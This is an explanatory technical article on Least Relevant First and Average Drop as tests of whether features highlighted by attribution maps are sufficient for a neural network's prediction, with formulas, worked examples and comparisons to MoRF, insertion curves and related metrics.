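# Least Relevant First and Average Drop as tests of whether the features an attribution map highlights are sufficient

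## What it means for highlighted features to be sufficient

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score that estimates how much that feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features may be pixels, patches of an image or words in a text. If a neural network classifies a photograph as a duck, an attribution map for the class "duck" might give high scores to the pixels of the bill and scores near zero to those of the water. Researchers use these maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, because a network's prediction involves more arithmetic than any person can follow.

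Methods for computing attribution maps often disagree about the same prediction. Least Relevant First and Average Drop are two tests for judging between them. Both are based on the idea that if a map highlights the right features, those features should be sufficient in the logical sense, meaning that the model should reach its prediction from them alone. In Least Relevant First, the tester removes the lowest-scored features first and tracks how long the model keeps its prediction. In Average Drop, the tester shows the model only the highlighted part of the image and measures how much its confidence drops.

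### Reading an attribution map

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define attribution formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and returns scores S₁(x), …, S_C(x), one for each of C classes. The analyst picks a class c, and the attribution method returns N numbers R₁, …, R_N, where R_i is the contribution of feature x_i to S_c. These numbers form the map when arranged in the shape of the image, usually with red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones.

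A positive score marks a feature that pushed the output for class c up, a negative score marks one that pushed it down, and a zero marks one that made no difference. The scores depend on the class, and even blank pixels can count for or against it. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) includes a map for the wrong answer, 9, computed on a picture of a handwritten 3. The blank upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, is blue (negative) because the gap counts against a 9. The blank lower left is red (positive) because a 9 has no stroke there either.

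Some attribution methods discard the sign of a feature's effect. Gradient saliency maps, for instance, take the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to each pixel, so a bright pixel may be evidence for or against the class. The sign matters for any test that starts with the lowest-scoring features. In a signed map, those features count against the class, and removing them can raise the class score, as Ancona and colleagues saw when they removed pixels from images of handwritten digits.

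Even "contribution" has more than one meaning. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if invested in x₂ and only $1.05 if invested in x₁, but x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Two methods can therefore rank the same features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Removal tests measure how a feature's presence changes the output, so they suit maps that show how much of the existing total came from each feature.

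### Why there is no correct map to compare with

An attribution map for a network trained on real data can't be checked against the correct map, because nobody has it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that people might mean by a correct map. It could show the features that make the label true in the world, such as the tumour in a scan, or the features that drive the model's output, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. A radiologist can outline the tumour, but the outline doesn't show which features drive the model's output, because the model may have learned to rely on something else in the scan.

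When a map highlights the background, either the map is wrong or the model really does use the background, and Ancona and colleagues note how difficult it is to tell which. Human judges cannot settle the question because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, people who understood the model would not need the interpretation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a result that, under very general assumptions, even a large positive attribution from the classical methods does not establish that the feature matters to the prediction.

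Synthetic data partly solve this problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with separate parts such as beaks and wings. An experimenter can generate the same bird without its wings and take the change in the model's output as the importance of the wings. With a photograph of a real bird, the experimenter has to paint something where the wings were. For natural images, researchers use indirect tests instead, and there are many of them. A review that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

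### Class scores and removal

A removal test tracks the class score, which is the model's output for the class being explained. This score can be a logit or a probability. The logit is the raw value from the network's last linear layer. The softmax function turns all the logits z into probabilities that sum to one, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and researchers often call p_c the model's confidence.

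A class's logit and its confidence can change by very different amounts. Suppose a model has two classes with logits of 12 and 5, which give a confidence of 99.9% in the first class. If removing half the image lowers the first logit to 8 and leaves the second unchanged, the logit falls by a third but the confidence only falls to 95.3%. Confidence also depends on the other classes, so it can rise because the removal lowered another class's logit more. Samek and colleagues used the score from the last linear layer when they compared ways of removing pixels, whereas Average Drop uses confidence.

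To remove a feature, the tester replaces its value with one that should carry no information, such as zero, the mean over a dataset, random noise, blur or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. This only simulates removal, because an ordinary image classifier needs a value for every pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods based on simulated removal. Some insert neutral values, some average the model's output over many possible values of the missing feature, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which determines what a factor does by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor.

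The order in which features are removed matters as much as how they are removed. Most Relevant First (MoRF) starts with the features that have the highest attribution scores, and a map does well if the class score falls quickly. Least Relevant First (LeRF) starts with the lowest-scoring features, and a map does well if the class score falls slowly.

### Necessity and sufficiency

These two orders correspond to two ideas from logic. A condition is necessary for a statement if the statement is false without it, and sufficient if it makes the statement true regardless of anything else. In "A and B", each part is necessary but not sufficient, because the statement is true only if both parts are. In "A or B", each part is sufficient but not necessary, because either one alone makes the statement true.

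*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) adds the case of "(A and B) or (C and D)". No single letter is necessary or sufficient, but the pair A and B is sufficient, and so is the pair C and D. A map with one score per letter cannot show which letters belong together.

A toy model from the same paper shows how redundancy can make a removal test misleading. The model computes max(x₁, x₂) and ignores a third feature, x₃. All three features equal 1, so the output is 1. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other still equals 1. An experimenter who removed one feature at a time would conclude that no feature matters. The ground truth that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute for synthetic data has the same limitation, because it scores each part by how much the output falls when only that part is removed.

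Suppose a bad map ranks the features x₃, x₂, x₁, with the useless one first, and a better map ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂. The maps tie under MoRF because in both cases the output stays at 1 for two removals and falls to 0 at the third. They differ under LeRF. With the bad map, the tester removes x₁ and then x₂, and the output falls to 0 after the second removal. With the better map, the tester removes x₂ and then x₃, and the output stays at 1 because x₁ is enough on its own.

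Wang and colleagues group LeRF with Average Drop as tests of whether highlighted features can "stand on their own", and they build a formal ordering on that idea. In its online survey of explanation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also distinguishes what MoRF measures from what LeRF measures, calling the first "correctness" and the second "completeness".

Whether an analyst should care more about necessity or sufficiency depends on which error they want to avoid. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that detects stop signs and has learned to use the pole. If the pole is necessary to the model, it will miss stop signs that have no pole. If the pole is sufficient, the model may report a stop sign wherever there is a bare pole, which Wang and colleagues consider the less dangerous mistake.

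LeRF and Average Drop test only whether the prediction holds after the tester removes everything the map scores low. Even if it does, the prediction may not have needed the remaining features, because other parts of the image might have supported it just as well.

### Where networks depart from the logic

These definitions fit a network only loosely, because a statement is either true or false, while a network's confidence may fall gradually, say from 98% to 61%, as features are removed. Nothing in the model fixes the point at which the prediction no longer holds. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) handles this by applying a threshold to a continuous output. In its example, a loan applicant is less interested in why her credit score is exactly what it is than in why it falls below 700. LeRF and Average Drop instead measure how much of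 the confidence remains, which makes sufficiency a matter of degree.

The harder problem is defining what it means for a feature to be absent. In logic, A can be false, but a pixel set to black is still a pixel, and a model that has learned to respond to shadows or holes may respond to a black patch in the same way. Wang and colleagues concede that removal by a baseline value is "an imperfect analogy", and the choice of replacement value can change the test's result for the same map. Watson and colleagues avoid committing to one value by letting the other features vary. They define the probability of sufficiency as the share of cases with the given outcome among all cases in which the chosen features hold. This measure still requires a choice of distribution for the features that vary.

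Extra features can also lower a network's score for a class, because some features count against that class. Part of an image can therefore score higher than the whole image. This can't happen under the logical definition, where if A is sufficient for "A or B", no further fact can change that.

Features also interact. Jacovi and Goldberg note that removal tests of heatmaps assume different parts of the input contribute independently, but they don't endorse this assumption. A model that computes "(A and B) or (C and D)" violates it, because the effect of A depends on whether B is present. Watson and colleagues address this by scoring sets of features. LeRF removes features in growing groups, so it captures some of the interaction, but it still takes the removal order from a map that gives each feature a single number.

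### Faithfulness and plausibility

A person who looks at an attribution map usually judges whether the bright region falls on the object, not whether the highlighted features are sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to people its plausibility, and how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output its faithfulness. Removal tests bear on faithfulness. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, and the consequences can be serious. For example, a judge who sees such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

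An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, so users would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

A map that highlights exactly the object does not necessarily highlight sufficient features. Samek and colleagues show a plausible-looking map that highlights every stroke of a handwritten 3 and nothing else. The strokes alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9, because that requires the gaps on the left, which the map does not highlight.

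In the breast MRI experiments that Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, highlighting the lesion was a poor guide to how a method would score. Their model sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. In the malignant case displayed, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion. They then restored patches to an empty scan from the highest score down and summarised the model's confidence as patches were added, with higher values better. A random order of patches scored 0.505. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal activations by gradients, scored 0.637. Grad-SAM, which applies gradients to a transformer's attention, scored 0.525, inside the 95% confidence interval for the random order. These figures average over all three classes, including scans with no lesion, and the model classified only 57% of test scans correctly,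 so the size of this mismatch may not carry over to stronger models.

*Feature salience* (2026) points out that informative structures in images tend to stand out visually, as brain lesions do against the surrounding tissue. This may be one reason why maps look right so often, since a method that only followed contrast would highlight the lesion regardless of which features the model used.

Judging by eye also leads to the opposite mistake of rejecting a faithful map. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps close to what they expect and penalise maps that may reflect the network better. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a map that highlights the water looks wrong but is faithful. A tester who kept only the water would find that the model still predicts a boat.

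## Running the Least Relevant First test

In a Least Relevant First run, the tester removes parts of an image in order, starting with those that rank lowest in the map. If the map is good, the class score should drop sharply only near the end.

### The procedure

The test needs a trained model, an attribution method, a set of test images and a replacement value for removed pixels.

1. Choose the class to explain, usually the one that the model predicts for the intact image, and compute an attribution map for it. Keep this class for the whole run, even if the model later favours another.
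2. Divide the image into regions, add up the scores of the pixels in each region, and rank the regions from the highest total to the lowest.
3. Record the class score for the intact image.
4. Replace the lowest-ranked region and record the class score again. Then replace the next-lowest region too, leaving the first one replaced, and carry on until nothing of the original image remains.
5. Do the same for every test image and average the class scores at each step, which gives one curve.
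6. Report the area under this curve next to the area for random rankings of the same regions.

Samek and colleagues write the removals as a recursion. Let r₁, …, r_L be the regions in order from the highest score to the lowest, and let g(x, r) be the image x after the tester has replaced region r. Then

x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_{L+1−k}) for k = 1, …, L.

The index L+1−k falls from L at k = 1 to 1 at k = L, so the test starts with the lowest-ranked region and ends with the top-ranked one. Replacing r_{L+1−k} with r_k gives the MoRF formula.

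*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) scores LeRF by the area under the curve, where a larger area is better. The simplest way to compute the area is to take the mean of the L + 1 recorded scores. Some researchers instead join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the resulting trapezoids. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that this changes the total for every ranking by the same amount, because all rankings share the same first and last image. The choice can't change which map scores highest, but it makes areas from different papers hard to compare.

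Averaging over images matters because the method that scores better can change from one image to the next. Brunke and colleagues used MoRF to compare maps from Grad-CAM and RISE, a method that covers an image with random masks and weights each mask by the model's confidence on the masked image. Grad-CAM's map scored better on a photograph of a chimpanzee, while RISE's scored better on a photograph of a beacon. They report the same pattern for LeRF.

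The average also gives more weight to images that the model was confident about. Brunke and colleagues point out that an image that starts with a confidence of 0.4 usually has a much smaller area than one that starts at 0.9, however good its map. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by dividing each curve by its starting value. This works well for confidences, provided the starting value isn't tiny, but makes little sense for logits, which can be zero or negative.

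### A worked example

A model small enough to compute by hand shows how the curves behave. It takes four inputs and returns

f = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3·x₃ − 0.1·x₄ + 0.1.

All four inputs equal 1, which gives a class score of 0.9. Removing an input sets it to 0. Inputs x₁ and x₂ carry the same evidence, so either can replace the other. Input x₃ adds separate evidence, and x₄ counts against the class. Suppose an attribution map ranks the inputs in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄.

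| Inputs removed so far | LeRF removes | Class score | MoRF removes | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| 1 | x₄ | 1.0 | x₁ | 0.9 |
| 2 | x₂ | 1.0 | x₃ | 0.6 |
| 3 | x₃ | 0.7 | x₂ | 0.0 |
| 4 | x₁ | 0.1 | x₄ | 0.1 |
| Mean | | 0.74 | | 0.50 |

The LeRF curve first rises from 0.9 to 1.0 because removing x₄ takes away evidence against the class. Removing x₂ leaves the score at 1.0 because x₁ still supplies the maximum. The score drops only when the tester removes x₃ and x₁, the two inputs at the top of the map. The curve's mean is 0.74, the highest any ranking can reach on this model.

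In the MoRF run, the first removal doesn't change the score because x₂ compensates for the loss of x₁. The last removal raises the score from 0.0 to 0.1 because x₄ is the only input left and it counts against the class.

The score of 0.74 can be judged against what a random ranking would get on average, which is 0.60 over all 24 possible orders. A straight line from the starting score of 0.9 to the final score of 0.1 would average only 0.50, so it would be too easy a baseline. Hama and colleagues prove that random orders average to the straight line when features contribute independently, and that interactions between features can move the average away from it. Here the redundancy between x₁ and x₂ accounts for the whole difference of 0.10.

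Photographs are highly redundant, so a tester has to run random rankings and can't assume their curve is a straight line. In MoRF comparisons by Samek and colleagues, heatmaps beat random rankings by a much smaller margin on cluttered scenes than on photographs of objects. They attributed this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere.

### Region size, step size and cost

Region size is easy to confuse with step size, which is the number of regions the tester removes between two recordings. A larger step gives fewer points on the curve, but the images at those points stay the same. Larger regions change the images. Removing single pixels scatters small holes across the picture, and a model can often make up for a missing pixel from its neighbours, which are also gone when the tester removes whole patches.

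The size of the patch can change what the model responds to. In *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) built attribution maps by covering parts of a photograph with grey squares, and the maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

If the regions differ in size, summing pixel scores favours large regions, so the mean score per pixel is a fairer basis for the ranking. The horizontal axis should then show the share of the image removed, since one step may remove far more than another. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) runs LeRF and MoRF on three-dimensional scans and plots the curves against the fraction or number of regions removed, so that it can compare different ways of dividing up a scan.

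Each run takes L + 1 forward passes, or evaluations of the model, per image and per map. Brunke and colleagues removed one pixel at a time from images of 224 × 224 pixels, which takes 50,177 passes. Removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels would take 197. Each random ranking tested adds the same number of passes again. Because the order of removal depends only on the map, the tester can prepare all the altered images in advance and run them in batches.

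Samek and colleagues limited the computation in their MoRF experiments by replacing only the first 100 squares in each image. Each square was 9 × 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. Because they used random noise as the replacement, they repeated the process ten times. With 5,040 images, this adds up to about five million altered images for one heatmapping method on one dataset. Two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

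Stopping early suits MoRF, where the most informative removals come at the start, but in LeRF they come at the end. Removing the 100 lowest-ranked squares leaves 84% of the image intact, so an unchanged prediction at that point is very little evidence that the highlighted part is sufficient. A LeRF test of sufficiency therefore has to run to the end, or at least until only the highlighted region remains.

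### Ties

Samek and colleagues define the ranking with a strict inequality, so each region must have a higher score than the ones after it. No ranking satisfies this if two regions have equal scores. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses "greater than or equal", which permits ties but doesn't specify which tied feature goes first.

Ties are common. Gradient × Input, for example, multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, so every zero-valued pixel scores zero. On a handwritten digit, this can be most of the background. Sorting routines often leave tied pixels in storage order, so the tester removes the background row by row from the top. This is harmless if the replacement value is also zero, because nothing changes. If the replacement is grey, this order gives the map a spatial pattern that the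 attribution method never produced. Shuffling tied features at random and averaging over several shuffles avoids the problem.

### Negative scores

With a signed map, LeRF removes the strongest evidence against the class first. A map of absolute values moves that evidence up the ranking, among the features that support the class, so LeRF starts with the features that have the least effect.

In the four-input model, taking absolute values can change the LeRF result. Suppose the map's scores are 0.6 for x₁, 0.3 for x₃, 0 for x₂ and −0.1 for x₄. Their absolute values rank x₄ above x₂, so LeRF removes x₂ first instead of x₄. The class scores become 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1, and their mean falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The mean is higher with the signed map because removing x₄ raises the class score, and LeRF removes it one step sooner.

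*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also removes the least important pixels first, but it scores the absolute change in the output as a fraction of the original output. Lower scores are better, so a rise in the output is as bad as a fall of the same size. This reverses the result on the four-input model. The absolute map now scores better at the first removal, because the signed map's first removal changes the output and the absolute map's doesn't.

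*Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization* (2018) turns all pixels below a chosen quantile of the scores grey, checks whether the model still gives the same classification, and repeats this for quantiles from 0% to 100%. Because it checks only the classification, the test does not count gains in the model's confidence.

In a test of sufficiency, a map arguably shouldn't earn credit for pushing the class score above its starting value. The prediction held, and the extra confidence came from removing evidence against the class that the highlighted features already outweighed. To measure only how well the prediction holds, a tester can cap every recorded score at the starting value. With a cap of 0.9, the signed and absolute maps both average 0.70. The uncapped area also reflects whether the map identifies evidence against the class, which is a reasonable thing to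 test separately.

### The appendix in which LeRF began

Samek and colleagues introduced LeRF in 2015 to compare ways of removing pixels. They compared heatmaps with MoRF in the body of their paper and defined the reverse order in an appendix, where they tried out four replacement schemes:

- Uniform noise gives each pixel in the region a random colour, with all colours equally likely.
- Dirichlet noise also uses random colours, but draws them from a distribution that preserves the colour statistics of real images.
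- The constant method uses the average colour at that location over all images, so a pixel near the top, where there is often sky, tends to get a bright value.
- Blur smooths the region with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It is the only one of these methods that keeps local information from the image.

They reasoned that a good removal method should destroy the evidence for the class when the tester applies it to relevant regions and leave that evidence alone when the tester applies it to irrelevant ones. The gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves should therefore be wide. They call it the area between perturbation curves (ABPC):

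ABPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x_LeRF⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x_MoRF⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over images. In the four-input example it is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

Samek and colleagues ran the comparison on SUN397, a dataset of photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. All four removal methods used rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They then removed the most and the least relevant regions in separate runs and recorded the logit.

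Blur removed very little information. The MoRF curve stayed fairly flat, so the network could still recognise the scene after its most relevant regions were blurred. The constant colour did not lower the score abruptly either. The two kinds of noise gave much larger ABPC values, and Samek and colleagues used uniform noise for their main experiments.

This result supports noise less strongly than it seems to. Both curves, including the one for the least relevant regions, fell more steeply with noise than with blur or a constant colour. If those regions were irrelevant, the extra fall must have come from the noise disturbing the network. The steep MoRF curve could be partly due to the same disturbance, though a disturbance that affected both orders equally would cancel out of the ABPC. Later work found that the choice of replacement value can reverse which of two maps scores better.

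Samek and colleagues note that the ABPC depends on the quality of the heatmap, the class score and the removal method. In their appendix, they keep the heatmapping method fixed and vary the removal method. Comparing attribution methods instead requires using the same removal method for every map.

Researchers now use the ABPC mostly for that second purpose. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* reports it for medical scans, but averages over only the removals, leaving out the intact image. In the four-input example, this would turn 0.24 into 0.30. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports LeRF, MoRF and the difference between them for text models.

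A random ranking has an expected ABPC of zero however much the features interact, because reversing a random order gives another random order. Hama and colleagues prove this for their version of the two curves. But the ABPC can be large because of MoRF alone, which measures necessity, so a claim about sufficiency needs the LeRF area reported separately. The example map improves on the random average of 0.60 by 0.14 on LeRF and 0.10 on MoRF.

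### From comparing removal methods to comparing maps

Research on heatmaps themselves soon included tests that removed the lowest-scored pixels first. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) plots the classifier's score as pixels are removed lowest first, highest first and in random order, and finds that it falls fastest with the highest first. The paper then evaluates its heatmaps using only that order.

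Ancona and colleagues used LeRF to compare attribution methods in the first version of their 2017 paper. They credit Arras and colleagues with using it earlier on text. Unlike Samek and colleagues, they set features to zero, removed them one at a time rather than in patches, and continued until none of the original features remained. The only exception was Inception V3, a large image classifier, for which they removed 100 features per step to save time. They used a random order as the baseline for both LeRF and MoRF.

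Ancona and colleagues compared six methods: saliency maps, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a form of LRP, and Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and scores it by the change in output. The inputs included handwritten digits, small and large photographs, and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The researchers looked at how steep each curve was at the start and how far the output had moved once several features were removed.

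They added LeRF to check the signs of a map's scores. If the negative scores are right, removing those features first should raise the output, as happens with x₄ in the worked example. Their LeRF therefore tests whether the map has identified evidence against the class, and tests sufficiency only indirectly.

In the revised version of the paper, Ancona and colleagues show why a curve can be more informative than its area. For a handwritten zero, removing the pixels ranked highest by Occlusion-1 had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking did. A single area would not show this change. They attribute it to Occlusion-1 scoring each pixel in isolation, whereas Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels. They also report that on Inception V3 the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature's effect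 was positive or negative.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, had the same difficulty with signs. They ran LeRF on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and stopped after removing 5% of the pixels. As they removed the lowest-scored pixels, the class score rose with their own method but not with any other method they tried.

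This is fair evidence that the method finds evidence against the class, but it is less convincing as a comparison between methods. Yang and colleagues optimise each map against the model, partly so that masking the negative pixels raises the prediction. This is close to what the test measures, and the LeRF result became much worse when they removed that part of the objective. Since 95% of the image is still there when the run stops, the curves also don't show whether the top-scored pixels are sufficient. Anyone reproducing the test will find that the paper's description swaps the two sorting directions. It has LeRF starting from the highest score, which doesn't fit the paper's own account of the results.

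### LeRF and the insertion curve

Many papers report an insertion curve without mentioning LeRF. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an empty image, adds the features back from the highest score down, and records the class score at each step. A fast rise in the class score is good. Insertion curves, and deletion curves, which correspond to MoRF, are still standard in 2026. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as a common way to assess faithfulness and computes them with two removal methods because they are sensitive to settings such as the removal method.

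With a fixed replacement value, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards. After k steps of LeRF, the image contains the top L − k regions in their original form and replacement values everywhere else. After L − k steps of insertion, it contains exactly the same thing. The model receives the same image, so it returns the same score:

f(x_LeRF⁽ᵏ⁾) = f(x_insertion⁽ᴸ⁻ᵏ⁾).

In the four-input example, insertion starts with all inputs at 0 and a score of 0.1. Adding x₁ gives 0.7, adding x₃ gives 1.0, adding x₂ leaves it at 1.0, and adding x₄ lowers it to 0.9. These are the LeRF scores in reverse, so the mean is again 0.74.

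Hama and colleagues state the general rule that the area is the same in either direction along the same path between the input and the replacement image. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) likewise reports identical areas for removing and adding words when the attribution method gives each word one score. A paper that uses the same fixed replacement value for LeRF and insertion and lists them as separate evidence has therefore counted one result twice.

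The identity depends on the altered images being the same in both directions. If the tester draws new random noise for each run, LeRF and insertion produce different images at matching steps, so their curves differ in any single run. The curves still agree on average over many draws, provided the noise in each region is independent of the rest. Drawing one noise image at the start and using it for both tests restores the identity.

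Least Relevant First removal also differs from insertion when regions overlap. If two patches share pixels, removing the lower-ranked one removes part of the higher-ranked one, whereas insertion restores the higher-ranked patch whole.

The most common exception comes from how researchers usually run the insertion test. The researchers who introduced it in 2018 started from a blurred copy of the image, while their deletion test replaced pixels with a constant colour. Hama and colleagues explain that the insertion test uses blur because the highest-scored pixels often form a rounded patch, which the model might mistake for a balloon on a plain grey background. Blur avoids the artificial outline, but a model that is good at recognising blurred images can recover some of what the blur was supposed to hide.

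A tester who runs LeRF with grey and insertion from a blurred start therefore gets two different curves from one ranking. Both include the model's response to the intact image, but the LeRF curve ends with its response to plain grey, while the insertion curve starts with its response to a blurred photograph. Brunke and colleagues warn that the blur in the original insertion test, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, can leave the confidence in the class far above zero before the tester restores any pixels. They doubled the standard deviation to 10, which brought the confidence to about zero.

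## Running the Average Drop test

Average Drop needs only two class scores per image, one for the whole image and one for the part that the map highlights, whereas a Least Relevant First run tracks the score through many removals. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test to compare the attribution method of the same name with the older Grad-CAM.

### From attribution map to explanation map

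Both methods compute their maps from a network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid. The tester first upsamples the map, interpolating between grid cells until it is as large as the image, and then multiplies the map and the image pixel by pixel. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the product the explanation map:

E^c = L^c ∘ I,

where I is the image, L^c is the upsampled attribution map for class c, and ∘ means multiplying the entries at matching positions. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a pixel with a score of 1 keeps its brightness, a pixel with a score of 0.5 loses half of it, and a pixel with a score of 0 turns black.

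The class c is the one that the model predicts for the intact image. The tester runs the model on the explanation map and records its confidence in that same class, even if the model now favours another. If Y_i is the confidence on intact image i and O_i is the confidence on its explanation map, the score over N images is

Average Drop = (100/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i.

A lower Average Drop is better. In the paper's example, the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 50%. The maximum in the formula sets the drop to zero for any image on which the confidence rises.

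The paper's formula omits the division by N, although the text describes an average over the dataset. Read literally, the formula would give 150% for three images if the model's confidence fell by half on each.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect some drop even from a good map, possibly because the explanation map removes context. Average Drop therefore has no obvious passing score, and they use it to compare two methods on the same images. They also observe that the drop on ImageNet was larger for networks with higher error rates, so comparing scores from different models makes little sense.

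The test takes much less compute than LeRF. It needs one forward pass on the intact image, which all the maps being compared can share, and one more for each map.

### Increase in Confidence and Win %

Removing part of an image sometimes raises the confidence, for instance when the background was distracting. Since Average Drop counts these cases as zero, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report separately how often they occur:

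Increase in Confidence = (100/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} 1[O_i > Y_i],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Higher is better. The size of the rise makes no difference, so going from 0.900 to 0.901 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9.

Their third measure, Win %, is the percentage of images on which the confidence falls less with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM. It requires a second method for comparison, and it ignores the size of each win. A method could win narrowly on 70% of images but have the worse Average Drop because it loses by wide margins on the other 30%.

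The test also needs a rule for ties. The Win % figures for the two methods should add up to 100% if there are no ties, and to less if neither method gets credit for a tie. In the 2017 results for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects, they add up to 100.91%. This could be because some ties were counted for both methods, or because of a misprint.

### Three images worked by hand

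Suppose a model gives the following confidences.

| Image | Intact image | Explanation map | Drop before clipping | Drop after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5.6% | 0% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | | | 31.5% | 33.3% |

The Average Drop is 33.3%. Increase in Confidence is also 33.3%, because confidence rose on one of the three images. Without clipping, the rise on image B would offset part of the loss on the others and lower the mean to 31.5%.

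Clipping serves the same purpose as capping a LeRF curve at its starting value. It also makes the score sensitive to how much the change in confidence varies between images. Suppose two images both start with a confidence of 0.8, and the explanation maps take one to 0.6 and the other to 1.0. The mean confidence is still 0.8, but the Average Drop is 12.5%, whereas it would be 0% if both images had stayed at 0.8.

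Images A and C contribute equally to the average, although A loses 0.40 in confidence and C loses only 0.05. The model's confidence for image C was only 0.10 to begin with, which can be enough to make a class the top prediction when there are 1,000 classes. C's loss of 0.05 doubles the Average Drop from 16.7% to 33.3%.

A tester can instead divide the total confidence lost by the total confidence at the start, which gives 0.45/1.80, or 25%. This weights each image by the model's starting confidence. This metric differs from the one in the 2017 paper, so a tester who prefers it should report it under another name.

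Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, also report Average Gain, which measures the size of the rises:

Average Gain = (100/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} max(0, O_i − Y_i) / (1 − Y_i).

The denominator is the most the confidence could rise. On image B, the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is half of the possible rise and counts as 50%, so the Average Gain over the three images is 16.7%. This measure gives extra weight to images at the other end of the scale, where the confidence is already close to 1. For example, a rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 also counts as 50%.

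### Soft masks

The explanation map in the 2017 definition uses a soft mask, which scales each pixel's brightness in proportion to its score. The result therefore depends on the scores themselves as well as their order, whereas LeRF uses only the order.

A model with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Both pixels equal 1 in the intact image, and the model's confidence in the class is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3))),

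which is 0.953 for the intact image. Suppose one map scores the pixels 1 and 0.5, and two others are the same map multiplied by a constant.

| Map | Confidence on the explanation map | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.881 | 7.5% |
| (0.5, 0.25), the first map halved | 0.378 | 60.4% |
| (1.5, 0.75), the first map times 1.5 | 0.989 | 0% |

All three maps rank the first pixel above the second and give it twice the score. Halving the original map darkens the whole image and raises the drop from 7.5% to 60.4%. Multiplying the original map by 1.5 makes the first pixel brighter than in the original image, and the image then counts towards Increase in Confidence.

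Rescaling every map to the 0–1 range removes the effect of the constant, but there are two common ways to do it. Dividing by the highest score turns all three maps into (1, 0.5), with a drop of 7.5%. Min-max rescaling, (L − min L)/(max L − min L), always sends the lowest score to zero, so it turns all three into (1, 0), with a drop of 23.3%. The description "maps normalised to 0–1" could refer to either method.

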